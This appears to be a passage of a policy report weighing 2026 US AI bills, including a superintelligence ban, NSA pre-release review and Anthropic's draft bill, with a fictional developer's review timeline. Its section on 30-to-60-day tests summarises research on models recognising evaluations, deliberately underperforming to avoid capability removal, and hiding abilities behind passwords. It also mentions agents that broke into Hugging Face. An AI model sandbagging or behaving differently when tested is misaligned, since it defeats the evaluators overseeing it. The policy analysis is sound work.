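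The narrower definition may not limit the bill much. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill also bans systems with "precursor characteristics," such as the ability to deceive humans, change their own functions or help design weapons. Crowell & Moring lists speeding up AI research and breaking into secured systems among the bill's criteria. Today's best models already do both, so the bill could remove many current frontier models from the market, though Casar said it would not pause all AI.

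Development of the most advanced systems would stop until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit plans before building a model and get the department's approval before releasing it. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. A company could be forced to dissolve, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty" (MeriTalk, *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, 2026).

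The pause has no time limit. If the department took a year to open and write its rules, American developers would miss about a tenfold increase in the length of tasks their models can complete, at the pace METR measured. Unlike a 30-day review, the pause would also stop work on the next model. A year-long pause would be longer than the seven-month American lead, so the competition argument is much stronger against this bill than against mandatory testing.

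Sanders' answer is an agreement with China. In the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), he recalls that Ronald Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev, "a communist." The comparison supports a treaty better than it supports this bill. The United States kept deploying medium-range missiles in Europe while Reagan negotiated, and removed them only after both countries had agreed to inspections. Sanders' bill would start the American pause whether or not China agreed to anything. Trump declined to discuss limits on development when he met Xi the day after Sanders and Casar introduced the bill.

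The bill also calls for export controls, a more practical response because they could slow China while American developers waited. In March, before the break-in, Sanders had gone further with a bill to stop construction of large AI data centers until Congress passed AI safety laws. That bill would also restrict exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws, according to congress.wiki's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

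### Whether a ban makes testing look moderate

A 30-day test looks mild next to a ban, which sociologists call the radical flank effect. Herbert Haines found in a 1984 study of the civil rights movement that donations to moderate groups rose as more radical groups became prominent. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested the idea in two online experiments with 2,772 people, published in 2022. Radical tactics, such as destroying property, made people more sympathetic to a moderate group in the same movement, but radical demands alone did not. Sanders and Casar have made a radical demand through an ordinary tactic, introducing a bill, so the experiments give little reason to expect their proposal to help a testing mandate. Senators who face lobbyists and primary voters may also react differently from people in an online study.

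The evidence from Washington is mixed on whether the proposed ban increased support for milder regulation. About a week after Sanders announced it, OpenAI called for "mandatory, capability-based national regulation," including testing standards and independent assessments. OpenAI may have wanted a milder alternative to the ban, but Hawley's new investigation and an Anthropic researcher's resignation with a public warning about AI, both that same week, could also explain the timing. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar but asked for "a more measured approach." His group had endorsed the Kill Switch Act in July, before the ban was announced, so the ban was not the reason for his support.

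Trump's reaction suggests that strict proposals can also make it easier to dismiss modest ones. When AI executives called for a slowdown in September, he wrote that strong regulation would drive their industry "into oblivion and bankruptcy." On September 22 he told the United Nations, "We will only encourage superintelligence," according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. In neither statement did he distinguish requiring tests from imposing a ban. Still, Thierer attacked the much milder Kill Switch Act before the proposed ban was announced, so opponents did not need the ban as an excuse to reject milder bills.

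The ban could do more harm by dividing Democrats. Casar wants it to be a top priority for the new majority. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat who cosponsored it, also plans a bill against models that can improve themselves, which would apply until federal safeguards exist. If progressives refused to support testing without a pause, House leaders could lose about 40 of their votes and still pass a testing bill. In the Senate, the bill would need another Republican vote for every Democrat who held out. But the ban's sponsors call their bill a starting point, and it already includes federal approval before release, so they could vote for a testing law as a first step without giving up the ban.

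## The American AI Security Act: NSA review with a deadline

The American AI Security Act would make developers submit their models for testing before release, but it would give the testers a deadline. Gottheimer announced the bill on September 18, 2026, and introduced it with Lawler on November 10. By contrast, the Kill Switch Act would let officials stop a model that nobody has tested, and the proposed superintelligence ban would hold models back until a new department wrote its rules.

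Gottheimer is the top Democrat on the House Intelligence subcommittee that oversees the NSA. When Trump signed the June order on voluntary testing, Gottheimer said it "lacks real teeth." He wanted companies to share dangerous models with the government and operators of critical infrastructure before releasing them (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, 2026).

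### What the NSA would examine

MeriTalk reports that the Commerce Department would write the regulations for covered models, in coordination with the Defense Department and the NSA. An agency can update regulations faster than Congress can amend a statute. But leaving the rules to Commerce would also give the sitting administration a lot of control, and a Commerce Secretary who disliked mandatory testing could write them narrowly or slowly.

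Developers would have to give the NSA access to the model and information about its training, the company's own safety tests and its deployment plans. These records would save the testers time. If the company's tests had already shown that a model could break into hospital software, the NSA could start by testing the model's safeguards instead of measuring that ability again.

The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill has a much longer list that includes scheming and harm to labor markets. A short list is easier to test for, but this one leaves out loss of control. The NSA might have found that the agents that attacked Hugging Face could carry out such an attack, but not tested whether they would try it on their own.

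The review would last 30 days, and the NSA could extend it once by another 30, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. After that, the developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deploying the model. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill has no such requirement.

A developer would also need a review before deploying a substantially modified version of a model. Without this rule, a company could submit a weak model and strengthen it after approval. But the rule could delay urgent safety fixes. If a change like the new classifier that Anthropic added to Fable 5 in June counted as a substantial modification, the review alone could take longer than the whole 18-day halt. Commerce could avoid this delay by letting developers install safety fixes at once and having the NSA check them afterwards.

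The review comes before release or deployment, so it would probably not cover a model that a company uses only to build its next one. Gottheimer and Moran announced another Gottheimer bill, the RSI Safety Act, on AI systems that improve themselves, on November 24, according to Targeted News Service.

### One release, reviewed on time and late

Northmere, the fictional developer, submits its model to the NSA on April 3, 2027, and plans to release it on May 3. The model still has the weakness that lets a skilled attacker use it against hospitals. The table shows what happens to the model in two reviews.

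| Date | If the NSA is on time | If the NSA is late |
|---|---|---|
| April 3 | Northmere submits the model | Northmere submits the model |
| April 26 | The NSA reports the weakness and recommends a repair | Testers are busy with other companies' models |
| May 3 | Northmere misses its planned date because it is still making the repair | The NSA takes its 30-day extension |
| May 8 | Northmere releases the repaired model | Testing continues |
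| June 2 | The repaired model has been on sale for 25 days | The deadline passes and Northmere releases the model unrepaired |
| June 12 | No further step | The NSA finds the weakness |

When the NSA is on time, Northmere loses five days and criminals never get the vulnerable version. This assumes that the repair doesn't start a new review. If it did, and the NSA took another 30 days from May 8, the release would be delayed until June 7. Northmere would have done better if the agency had found nothing, so a company in its position would have a reason to make the smallest repair it could.

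If the NSA is late, default approval limits Northmere's delay to 30 days. The company can tell customers in April that the model will be available by June 2 unless the agency recommends changes. But for at least ten days, hospitals face a model that the government has not finished examining. After June 12, officials would probably have to use a different power to stop it, such as another export-control letter.

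Default approval is therefore most likely to let a dangerous model through when the agency is overloaded, such as when several companies submit models at once. It can also reward a developer for answering questions slowly. Congress could pause the deadline while the NSA waits for an answer, but the agency could then gain time by asking more questions.

Chemical regulation shows what can happen without default approval. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company could start making a new chemical after 90 days unless the Environmental Protection Agency objected. In 2016 Congress required the agency to reach a decision on every new chemical before production could begin. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2023 that the agency had since finished fewer than 10 percent of these reviews within 90 days. Staff shortages contributed to the delays, and an AI testing office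 could have them too. If the NSA fell that far behind under a law without default approval, developers could wait much longer than the 60 days this bill allows, and the United States could lose more of its lead over China.

Deadlines can also make reviewers hurry. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), by Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn, reported that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. Staff at the Food and Drug Administration disputed the data. Instead of hurrying, the NSA could issue sweeping recommendations on the 59th day. Since a model can't be released until they are carried out, the agency could hold it back without having finished testing it. Developers would need a quick way to challenge a recommendation.

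Merger law offers a useful compromise. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and usually wait 30 days. If officials do nothing, the companies can complete the deal, but the government can still sue to undo it. Congress could treat AI models the same way. If the NSA missed its deadline, Northmere could launch its model, but the model would not be certified as safe. The NSA would finish its tests, and Northmere would still have to make any repair the agency recommended on June 12.

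### Whether the government has enough testers

The NSA's workload depends heavily on how Commerce defines a substantial modification. Suppose five companies each submit four new models a year. With 30-day reviews, the NSA would have fewer than two models under review on an average day. If each model also had two major updates that needed review, and every review took 60 days, it would have about ten. Releases tend to come in clusters, so the number would be higher in the busiest weeks.

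CAISI could not take on much of this with its recent budget. A spending package that the House passed in January 2026 allowed it up to $10 million (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). At $250,000 a person for salary and overhead, that would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. The Great American AI Act draft would have authorized about ten times as much a year, but Congress would still have had to provide the money in a separate bill.

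The NSA is far larger, has had an AI Security Center since 2023, and employs some of the government's best hackers. But *The Record*, a cybersecurity news site, reported in May 2025 that the agency planned to cut up to 2,000 civilian jobs. AI companies can also pay the same specialists much more.

The Gottheimer-Lawler bill would make the NSA responsible for testing models for chemical, biological and radiological dangers as well as hacking. President Biden's 2024 national security memorandum on AI divided this work, giving the NSA classified tests of hacking ability and the Energy Department tests of nuclear and radiological risks. The NSA would probably need to borrow scientists from the national laboratories, which would run the tests under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill.

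Gottheimer argues that outside testing organizations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. This is a fair criticism of relying only on private assessors, as the FRONTIER Act does. Testers with clearances can compare a model's answers with classified information about weapons and foreign hackers' methods. But secrecy can make a problem harder to fix. If the NSA's finding is classified and none of Northmere's engineers has a clearance, the agency may be able to recommend a repair but not explain it.

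Gottheimer also wants more staff and money for the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps hospitals, water systems and local governments defend their computers. Senate appropriators proposed about $2.68 billion for it on November 12, roughly $77 million more than the year before. The money would not pay for testers at the NSA, but it could reduce the harm when a review misses something, because a model that is good at hacking does less damage to hospitals that have already fixed their software.

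### What a test of 30 to 60 days can find

A month is enough to measure many hacking skills. Testers can give a model copies of real networks to break into and compare the results with those of earlier models. The extension would be useful, since the government took about six weeks to handle GPT-5.6, from first access to wide release.

Some dangers take longer to find. The Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) that outside testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023. One of them said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. Testers have better tools now, but models also have many more capabilities to check.

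Biological risk is especially slow to measure because the most informative experiments involve observing people at work in a laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models or only the internet for tasks related to making a virus. About 5 percent of the AI group and 7 percent of the internet-only group completed the core tasks, not a meaningful difference. The trial ran from June to August 2025, so a similar one would take up most or all of a 60-day review, even if the NSA had recruited the participants beforehand. In practice, the agency would have to rely on written questions and computer simulations, and run human trials on models already public.

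Safeguards are harder to judge than skills, because testers have to guess what attackers will try. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that it had bypassed the safeguards of every system it tested, though the work was getting harder. Its experts needed about ten minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. Fable 5 went through long testing before its launch, but Amazon's researchers found their bypass within about two days of its release. A clean result from the NSA would mean that one group of testers had not found a bypass, and a much larger group would start trying on launch day.

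A model may also recognize that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to rate how likely a transcript was to come from a test rather than ordinary use. Given one transcript of each kind, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would give the test transcript the higher rating about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people. Newer models are probably better at this.

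A model's ability to recognize a test matters if the model then behaves differently. Meinke and colleagues, in *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), let Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet read a document saying that a high score in arithmetic would lead its developers to remove that ability. Its accuracy fell from 99 percent to 34 percent. The researchers had designed the situation to give the model a reason to underperform, and arithmetic is harmless. But an NSA review would create a similar incentive, since the agency might demand changes to a model that showed strong hacking skills.

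Testers can address this if they can retrain the model. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to hide an ability unless the user typed a password. Retraining on a few good examples of the task often restored the ability without the password. An examiner who can only send questions to a model cannot retrain it. The value of the NSA's review would therefore depend partly on whether "access" includes the model's weights or at least lets the agency retrain the model on the developer's computers.

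### A security agency and a bill against Chinese AI

Choosing the NSA as the tester makes the bill easier for Republicans to support. The agency already exists, so the bill avoids creating the kind of new regulator that the White House opposes, and Trump gave the NSA a leading part in his voluntary program. A member who distrusts safety regulators may still want an intelligence agency to check whether models can help with weapons. The idea has a Republican history too, since Mitt Romney, then a senator from Utah, led the group behind the 2024 bill for a federal AI review office. That bill would also have banned the deployment of risky models.

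Gottheimer had worked with Republicans on the NSA and AI before. In June 2025, he and three colleagues introduced a bill directing the agency to write a security playbook for protecting American AI, according to his office's *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Legislation to Defend American AI Innovation* (2025). The three included John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with China.

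Gottheimer also uses the competition argument. Responding to the White House's legislative framework, he described "a Cold War-era-style race with China" that the United States must win (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Framework*). When he announced the testing bill, he said it would help the country "win the race the right way." He thus accepts that the lead matters but denies that testing would lose it. The slogan doesn't show how long a review would take, but the bill limits it to 60 days.

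Trump seems unlikely to be persuaded. On September 19, the day after Gottheimer's announcement, he promised in a post that his administration "will not in any way hinder or stifle" the industry's growth, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). He did not mention the bill in the post, and he blamed Democrats for growing public concern about AI.

Gottheimer announced a second bill, the China FIREWALL Act, the same day and introduced it on October 1 with Nick LaLota, a New York Republican. It would bar Chinese open-weight models from government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them. Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi had proposed something similar in June 2025, with an exception for models approved by Congress and the White House budget office, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Moves to Block CCP-Linked AI From US Agencies*.

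The ban could also stop agencies from buying American products built with Chinese models. Cursor, a popular American coding tool, used Moonshot AI's Kimi to build its Composer 2 model, according to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*. Still, a purchasing rule is easier to defend in court than a general ban. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, warns that banning freely available Chinese models outright could violate the First Amendment.

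Senior Republicans support the idea. In November, Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, urged Congress to keep Chinese models out of federal systems and high-risk critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. A ban will not by itself create an alternative, since the lawmakers' report also found that no American open-weight models match the Chinese ones on both price and performance.

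Together, the two bills partly address the complaint that testing would delay American models while unreviewed Chinese ones stay on sale. If Northmere had to wait until June 2, federal agencies could not switch to a Chinese model in the meantime. But hospitals, banks and software companies still could, and they are a much larger market. The FIREWALL Act also does not speed up the NSA's reviews. It mainly lets members of Congress vote for testing without looking soft on China.

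One common argument for such bans also counts against the testing bill. Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, wrote to Lutnick that Chinese models may contain hidden backdoors and that "auditing produces limited assurances," according to Semafor's *Republican urges Trump administration to ban Chinese AI for contractors*. An NSA review of an American model would have some of the same limits. But the NSA would be better placed than someone auditing a downloaded Chinese model, because the American developer would have to explain how it trained the system.

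### Objections to the NSA as examiner

OpenAI complained that the limits on GPT-5.6 kept the best tools from defenders. The same complaint applies to this bill unless the NSA lets selected defenders use a model during the review, and Gottheimer's June statement suggests he is open to that. Companies also have reason to worry about theft. In 2016 and 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the NSA, so developers may prefer to have the agency test their models on the companies' own computers.

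The leaked tools also point to a conflict of interest. One of them, EternalBlue, exploited a Windows flaw that the NSA had kept secret for years for its own use. In May 2017, attackers built EternalBlue into the WannaCry worm, which disrupted at least a third of England's health service trusts. If the NSA saw Northmere's model find new flaws in hospital software, it could warn the software's makers or keep the flaws secret for its own operations. The agency is also becoming a customer of the companies it would examine. In May 2026, it started a task force with the military's Cyber Command to bring frontier models into Pentagon operations, according to Tech Policy Press's *May 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

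Civil liberties groups have long objected to the NSA's secrecy. The American Civil Liberties Union sued the agency in April 2024 for records on how it uses AI, arguing that the public knew too little about the effects on privacy. A review that gives the NSA a close look at the country's most popular AI products would add to these concerns, particularly if the agency could use what it learned for surveillance.

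Congress could reduce these problems without giving up the NSA's expertise. It could forbid the agency to use review material for intelligence work and require it to report software flaws to the companies that can fix them. It could also have CAISI receive the models and issue the recommendations, with the NSA running only the classified tests. Developers would then deal with a civilian office that can publish some of its results. Congress would have to fund that office with far more than $10 million a year.

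## Anthropic's draft bill and the companies' influence on Congress

The American AI Security Act would have the NSA examine a model before release. Anthropic has written a bill that would instead leave testing to developers and outside evaluators they pay. Politico published the confidential draft on October 16, 2026, while Anthropic was showing it to congressional offices. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*, an Anthropic spokesperson said the draft represents the Advanced AI Framework, a set of proposals from June.

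### What the draft would require

Anthropic's draft bill would require developers to test their models for serious risks and publish what they find. Developers would also need a safety framework, whistleblower protections and a system for reporting critical incidents to the Commerce Department, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. The FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower protections.

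Independent evaluators would regularly review each developer and its models. The evaluators would register with Commerce but would not need a license. The developer could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have 72 hours to tell Commerce.

The June framework applies to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual threshold. The developer must also earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Under these limits, the evaluators' duty to warn Commerce of an imminent danger would cover more developers than the FRONTIER Act, which gives that duty only to the assessors of the very largest developers. Northmere, the fictional developer, has spent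 $4 billion on AI over three years, so its evaluator would have to give that warning.

The government could stop a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Even then, Commerce would have to petition a federal court in Washington, D.C. (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The June framework had used a looser standard, "significant risk of catastrophic harm."

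### How it differs from the FRONTIER Act

| Question | FRONTIER Act, July text | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Can Commerce write detailed safety rules? | Yes, for safety frameworks and assessments | Hardly any |
| Who can be an evaluator? | A body that Commerce has licensed | Anyone who registers and certifies their own fitness |
| Who can stop a model? | The Secretary of Commerce, with immediate effect | A federal judge, if Commerce asks |
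| What can evaluators see? | Records, staff and systems, including internal models | Similar material, with stronger rules on access and evaluators employed continuously |
| Which state powers end? | Rules on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | The same, plus the power to suspend a model over catastrophic risk |

The lack of rulemaking would matter more each year. If evaluators kept missing a new kind of danger, Commerce could not order them to test for it, and Congress would have to pass another law. States could not require that testing either. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute argues that a law overriding state safety rules should at least create a federal system "that can evolve in time," as Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*.

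Charlie Bullock, who had also analyzed the FRONTIER Act, prefers the draft's rules on evaluators' access to information, though he thinks they have Fourth Amendment problems. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court held that hotel owners must have a chance to object before a neutral decision-maker when police demand their guest records. Congress could give developers a similar chance, with a short deadline to keep them from using it to stall an evaluation.

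The clause on state suspensions could affect a pending lawsuit. Eight states are suing OpenAI and want a judge to halt its testing of advanced models until it has adequate safeguards, according to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz. If the draft became law, OpenAI could argue that state courts cannot issue such an order on the grounds of catastrophic risk.

### Too weak, or too broad

Bullock credited Anthropic with proposing a "pretty reasonable" bill, which he said was more than other leading developers had done. But he found it weaker than the FRONTIER Act on rulemaking and emergency shutdowns, at a time when politics had moved toward stricter rules. He expects the lack of licensing to lead to the same competition to be lenient that he predicted among auditors in Illinois.

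Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry." Under the draft, a judge would have to decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, and consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Calvin noted that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model in use. A judge would probably consider that harm anyway, since it is the reason for the petition, but the omission would help a developer's lawyers.

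Anthropic's June framework opposed overriding state laws unless the federal law was at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. According to Mowshowitz's collection of reactions, Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, argued that Anthropic's draft bill doesn't meet that standard and is weaker than some existing state laws.

David Sacks, by then no longer the White House's AI adviser, attacked the draft for covering too many companies. He wrote that its 10^25 threshold would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley," according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). More companies will pass that threshold as computing gets cheaper. But if the final bill kept the framework's revenue and research spending thresholds, few startups would be covered.

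Sacks had accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "regulatory capture," or seeking rules that would protect it from smaller competitors. Jack Clark, an Anthropic cofounder, replied that simple rules with thresholds protecting startups could help the whole industry, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. The October draft only partly supports the charge. Fixed compliance costs burden smaller developers more, but Anthropic would also have to comply, and cheap, unlicensed evaluators would keep costs down for everyone.

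In August 2026, Sacks also criticized a proposal for an AI regulator modeled on FINRA, the private body that supervises American stockbrokers. He said Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, supported it. He called it a "DMV for AI" in which models would queue for approval, and added, "China's gonna win if we do this," according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). The objection has some force against a review with no deadline, but it does not apply to Anthropic's October draft because the draft would not make any developer wait for approval.

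### What Anthropic promised to change

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied within days. He admitted that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it to clarify that states can set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model.

Cimino made softer commitments on the other complaints. He defended a demanding standard for court orders but agreed that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used." He said the thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion came from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider them. Anthropic was also working on stricter incident reporting and on ways to stop developers from shopping for lenient evaluators.

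He said that the company had already updated the draft after the summer's incidents. Under the new version, a court could halt a model's internal use, and developers would have to report a model that broke out of containment and reached outside systems. OpenAI would therefore have had to report the Hugging Face break-in. Commerce still could not have stopped the models without showing an imminent risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage.

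### Whether a judge would protect a company from the president

Bullock said that even someone worried about AI might want a weaker emergency power, because a president who disliked an AI company could misuse a stronger power against it. Anthropic has cause to worry about this, since the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk under two laws in March 2026. The designations let the government stop contractors from using its products.

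Courts have split over the two designations. A federal court in California ruled in August that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements. In late September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The California ruling came about five months after the designation. If the government had needed a judge's approval first, it would have had to produce its evidence before the designation could do any harm.

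Seventeen former national security officials, who served under presidents of both parties, asked the Washington court to reconsider its ruling. They noted that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced the designation four days before he made the formal finding, which they called "the hallmark of pretext," according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They also invoked competition with China, warning that the government could lose access to advanced AI because of the ruling.

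But Anthropic's draft probably wouldn't have prevented the designations or the June halt. A designation limits who may buy a model but doesn't suspend it. Commerce sent the June letter under export law, and Cimino said the court procedure "doesn't replace" export controls or other national security powers. A president who wanted to punish a company could use those powers to avoid the court procedure. The FRONTIER Act would at least restrict some of them.

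A judge also couldn't act against a company the president favors unless Commerce asked. Under the draft, only Commerce could petition for an order, so if the Secretary refused, nobody else could seek one. Congress could let state attorneys general file petitions too.

Going to court also takes time. If criminals began using Northmere's model against hospitals on May 20, 2027, the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary stop it that day. Under Anthropic's draft, the model would stay online until a judge acted. Judges can issue temporary orders within hours in urgent cases, but Commerce would first have to prepare its evidence.

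Cimino compared the procedure to workplace safety law. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 generally requires the Labor Department to ask a court to stop work that puts people in imminent danger. A stricter 1977 mining law requires federal inspectors who find an imminent danger to order miners out at once, and lets the mine's operator challenge the order afterwards. Mowshowitz wants the mining law's approach for AI because some AI accidents could be impossible to undo.

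Congress could combine the two by letting Commerce stop a model for five days and requiring a judge to approve anything longer. Northmere's model would go offline on May 20, and the government would have to persuade a judge by May 25 to keep it offline. A punitive order would keep a company's model offline for days instead of weeks. This arrangement would also be easier to reconcile with *Freedman v. Maryland* than the FRONTIER Act's provisional order, which can last 45 days. It would fully protect companies only if the same rule covered export letters issued for safety reasons.

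### What the companies have asked for

Anthropic's position has changed considerably since 2025. In May of that year, it lobbied Congress against the proposed ban on state AI rules, according to Albergotti's *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (2025). CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* describes a June essay in which Amodei asked for federal transparency rules instead, and the company was still asking for a transparency standard in December. By June 2026, Amodei wanted mandatory tests for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

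OpenAI has moved in the same direction. In 2025 it opposed California's SB 53, warning that the bill could become the "CEQA of AI innovation," a reference to an environmental law that critics blame for slowing construction in the state (Albergotti, 2025, *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks*). In June 2026 it published a blueprint for a federal law that would require evaluations of severe risks and outside audits, and link these checks to government purchasing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the main requirements depend on testing methods that do not exist yet. The requirements could have little effect if Congress adopted the blueprint before anyone developed those methods.

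The companies still disagree over a Massachusetts bill that would make large developers hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months. Anthropic supports the bill, while Google and OpenAI object to it, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. OpenAI asked lawmakers to consider something closer to the Illinois law, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. The leaked version of Anthropic's draft federal bill could have overridden the Massachusetts rule.

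Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia have been less specific about federal testing. Google asked the White House in March 2025 to override state laws on frontier models, and Meta joined the push for a federal standard that November. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Hawley and Blumenthal's subcommittee in 2023 that he supported licensing for the most capable models. At Cruz's hearing in May 2025, he stressed the importance of getting American AI adopted around the world before China's. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said on a visit to the Capitol in December 2025 that state-by-state rules would halt the industry and endanger national security.

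The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz also wants a single national framework. Marc Andreessen, one of its founders, argued in a 2023 essay that the greatest risk of AI was that China would come to dominate it.

The companies have mostly used the competition argument against state laws and limits on open-weight models. In 2025, Altman used it against government approval before release, but OpenAI now asks for mandatory evaluations. In these statements, the companies don't estimate how much a 30-day test would shorten the American lead.

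### Money in the 2026 elections

AI companies' lobbying reports do not show how much they spend on any one bill. In 2024, OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying across all issues, Anthropic $720,000 and Meta more than $24 million. AI-funded groups spent much more on campaigns in 2026. The table gives the totals for the two main networks, taken from *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a Bloomberg story on NDTV Profit.

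| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| What it wants | Light federal rules | Stricter safety rules |
| Major donors | Andreessen, his partner Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Anthropic |
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

CNBC's count from federal filings is lower and runs only through October 20, two weeks before the election. By that date, Leading the Future had reported spending about $34 million on congressional races, and groups favoring stronger safeguards had reported spending $39 million, according to UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*.

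Anthropic provided half of the $80 million that Public First Action, part of the Public First network, had raised, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Meta put $65 million into its own political groups but took back $25 million before the election. Industry donors Andreessen and Horowitz, who also gave heavily outside the AI groups, contributed $116 million in total, mainly to Republicans, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler's *Dems made Big Tech a foil*.

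Leading the Future had a higher success rate, but it backed many candidates in safe seats, so the rate does not show that its spending was more effective. Several of its riskier picks lost, including Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, on whom it spent more than $4.1 million. Public First's winners included Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's AI law. Democrats did well across the country, so neither group can easily separate its effect from the national swing.

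The most expensive contest between the two was a Democratic primary for a House seat in New York. Leading the Future's Democratic committee spent $8.3 million against Bores, and an Anthropic-backed group spent about $15 million for him. Bores still lost, 39 percent to 35 percent, although he might have done worse without the group's help.

The victory also hurt Leading the Future. OpenAI employees protested, and Brockman canceled a second donation of $25 million. The investor Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again.

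The network's money also did not reliably buy candidates' agreement. It supported Obernolte in his June primary as one of its "proven legislative champions," according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC*, and weeks later he introduced the FRONTIER Act. In Florida, it spent more than $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, the Republican candidate for governor, and he then publicly supported state AI rules.

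Voters' views may influence Congress more than the donations do. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. In a CNBC survey, 52 percent of registered voters wanted companies to pause advanced AI until Congress passed rules, while 32 percent did not.

Companies can also influence a bill while senators are still writing it. Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were close to introducing a bill that would have allowed federal testing when disagreements with Anthropic put the deal on hold, according to Newsquawk, citing Punchbowl. Anthropic, the company that asks most openly for federal testing, wanted public disclosure of risks and objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to block models.

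## Chip controls and investment review: binding rules defended on China grounds

Congress is much closer to passing binding rules for American chipmakers than for American AI developers, and members of both parties cite China as the reason. American companies design the best AI chips, and China can't yet make enough good ones itself. When Congress forbids a sale, an American company loses money, but Chinese labs also have less computing power. Testing models before release also burdens American companies, but does much less to hold back their Chinese competitors.

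### Four bills for the defense act

In November 2026, lawmakers were circulating language from four bills for the annual defense authorization act, according to Lau and colleagues.

| Bill | What it would do | Who would have to comply |
|---|---|---|
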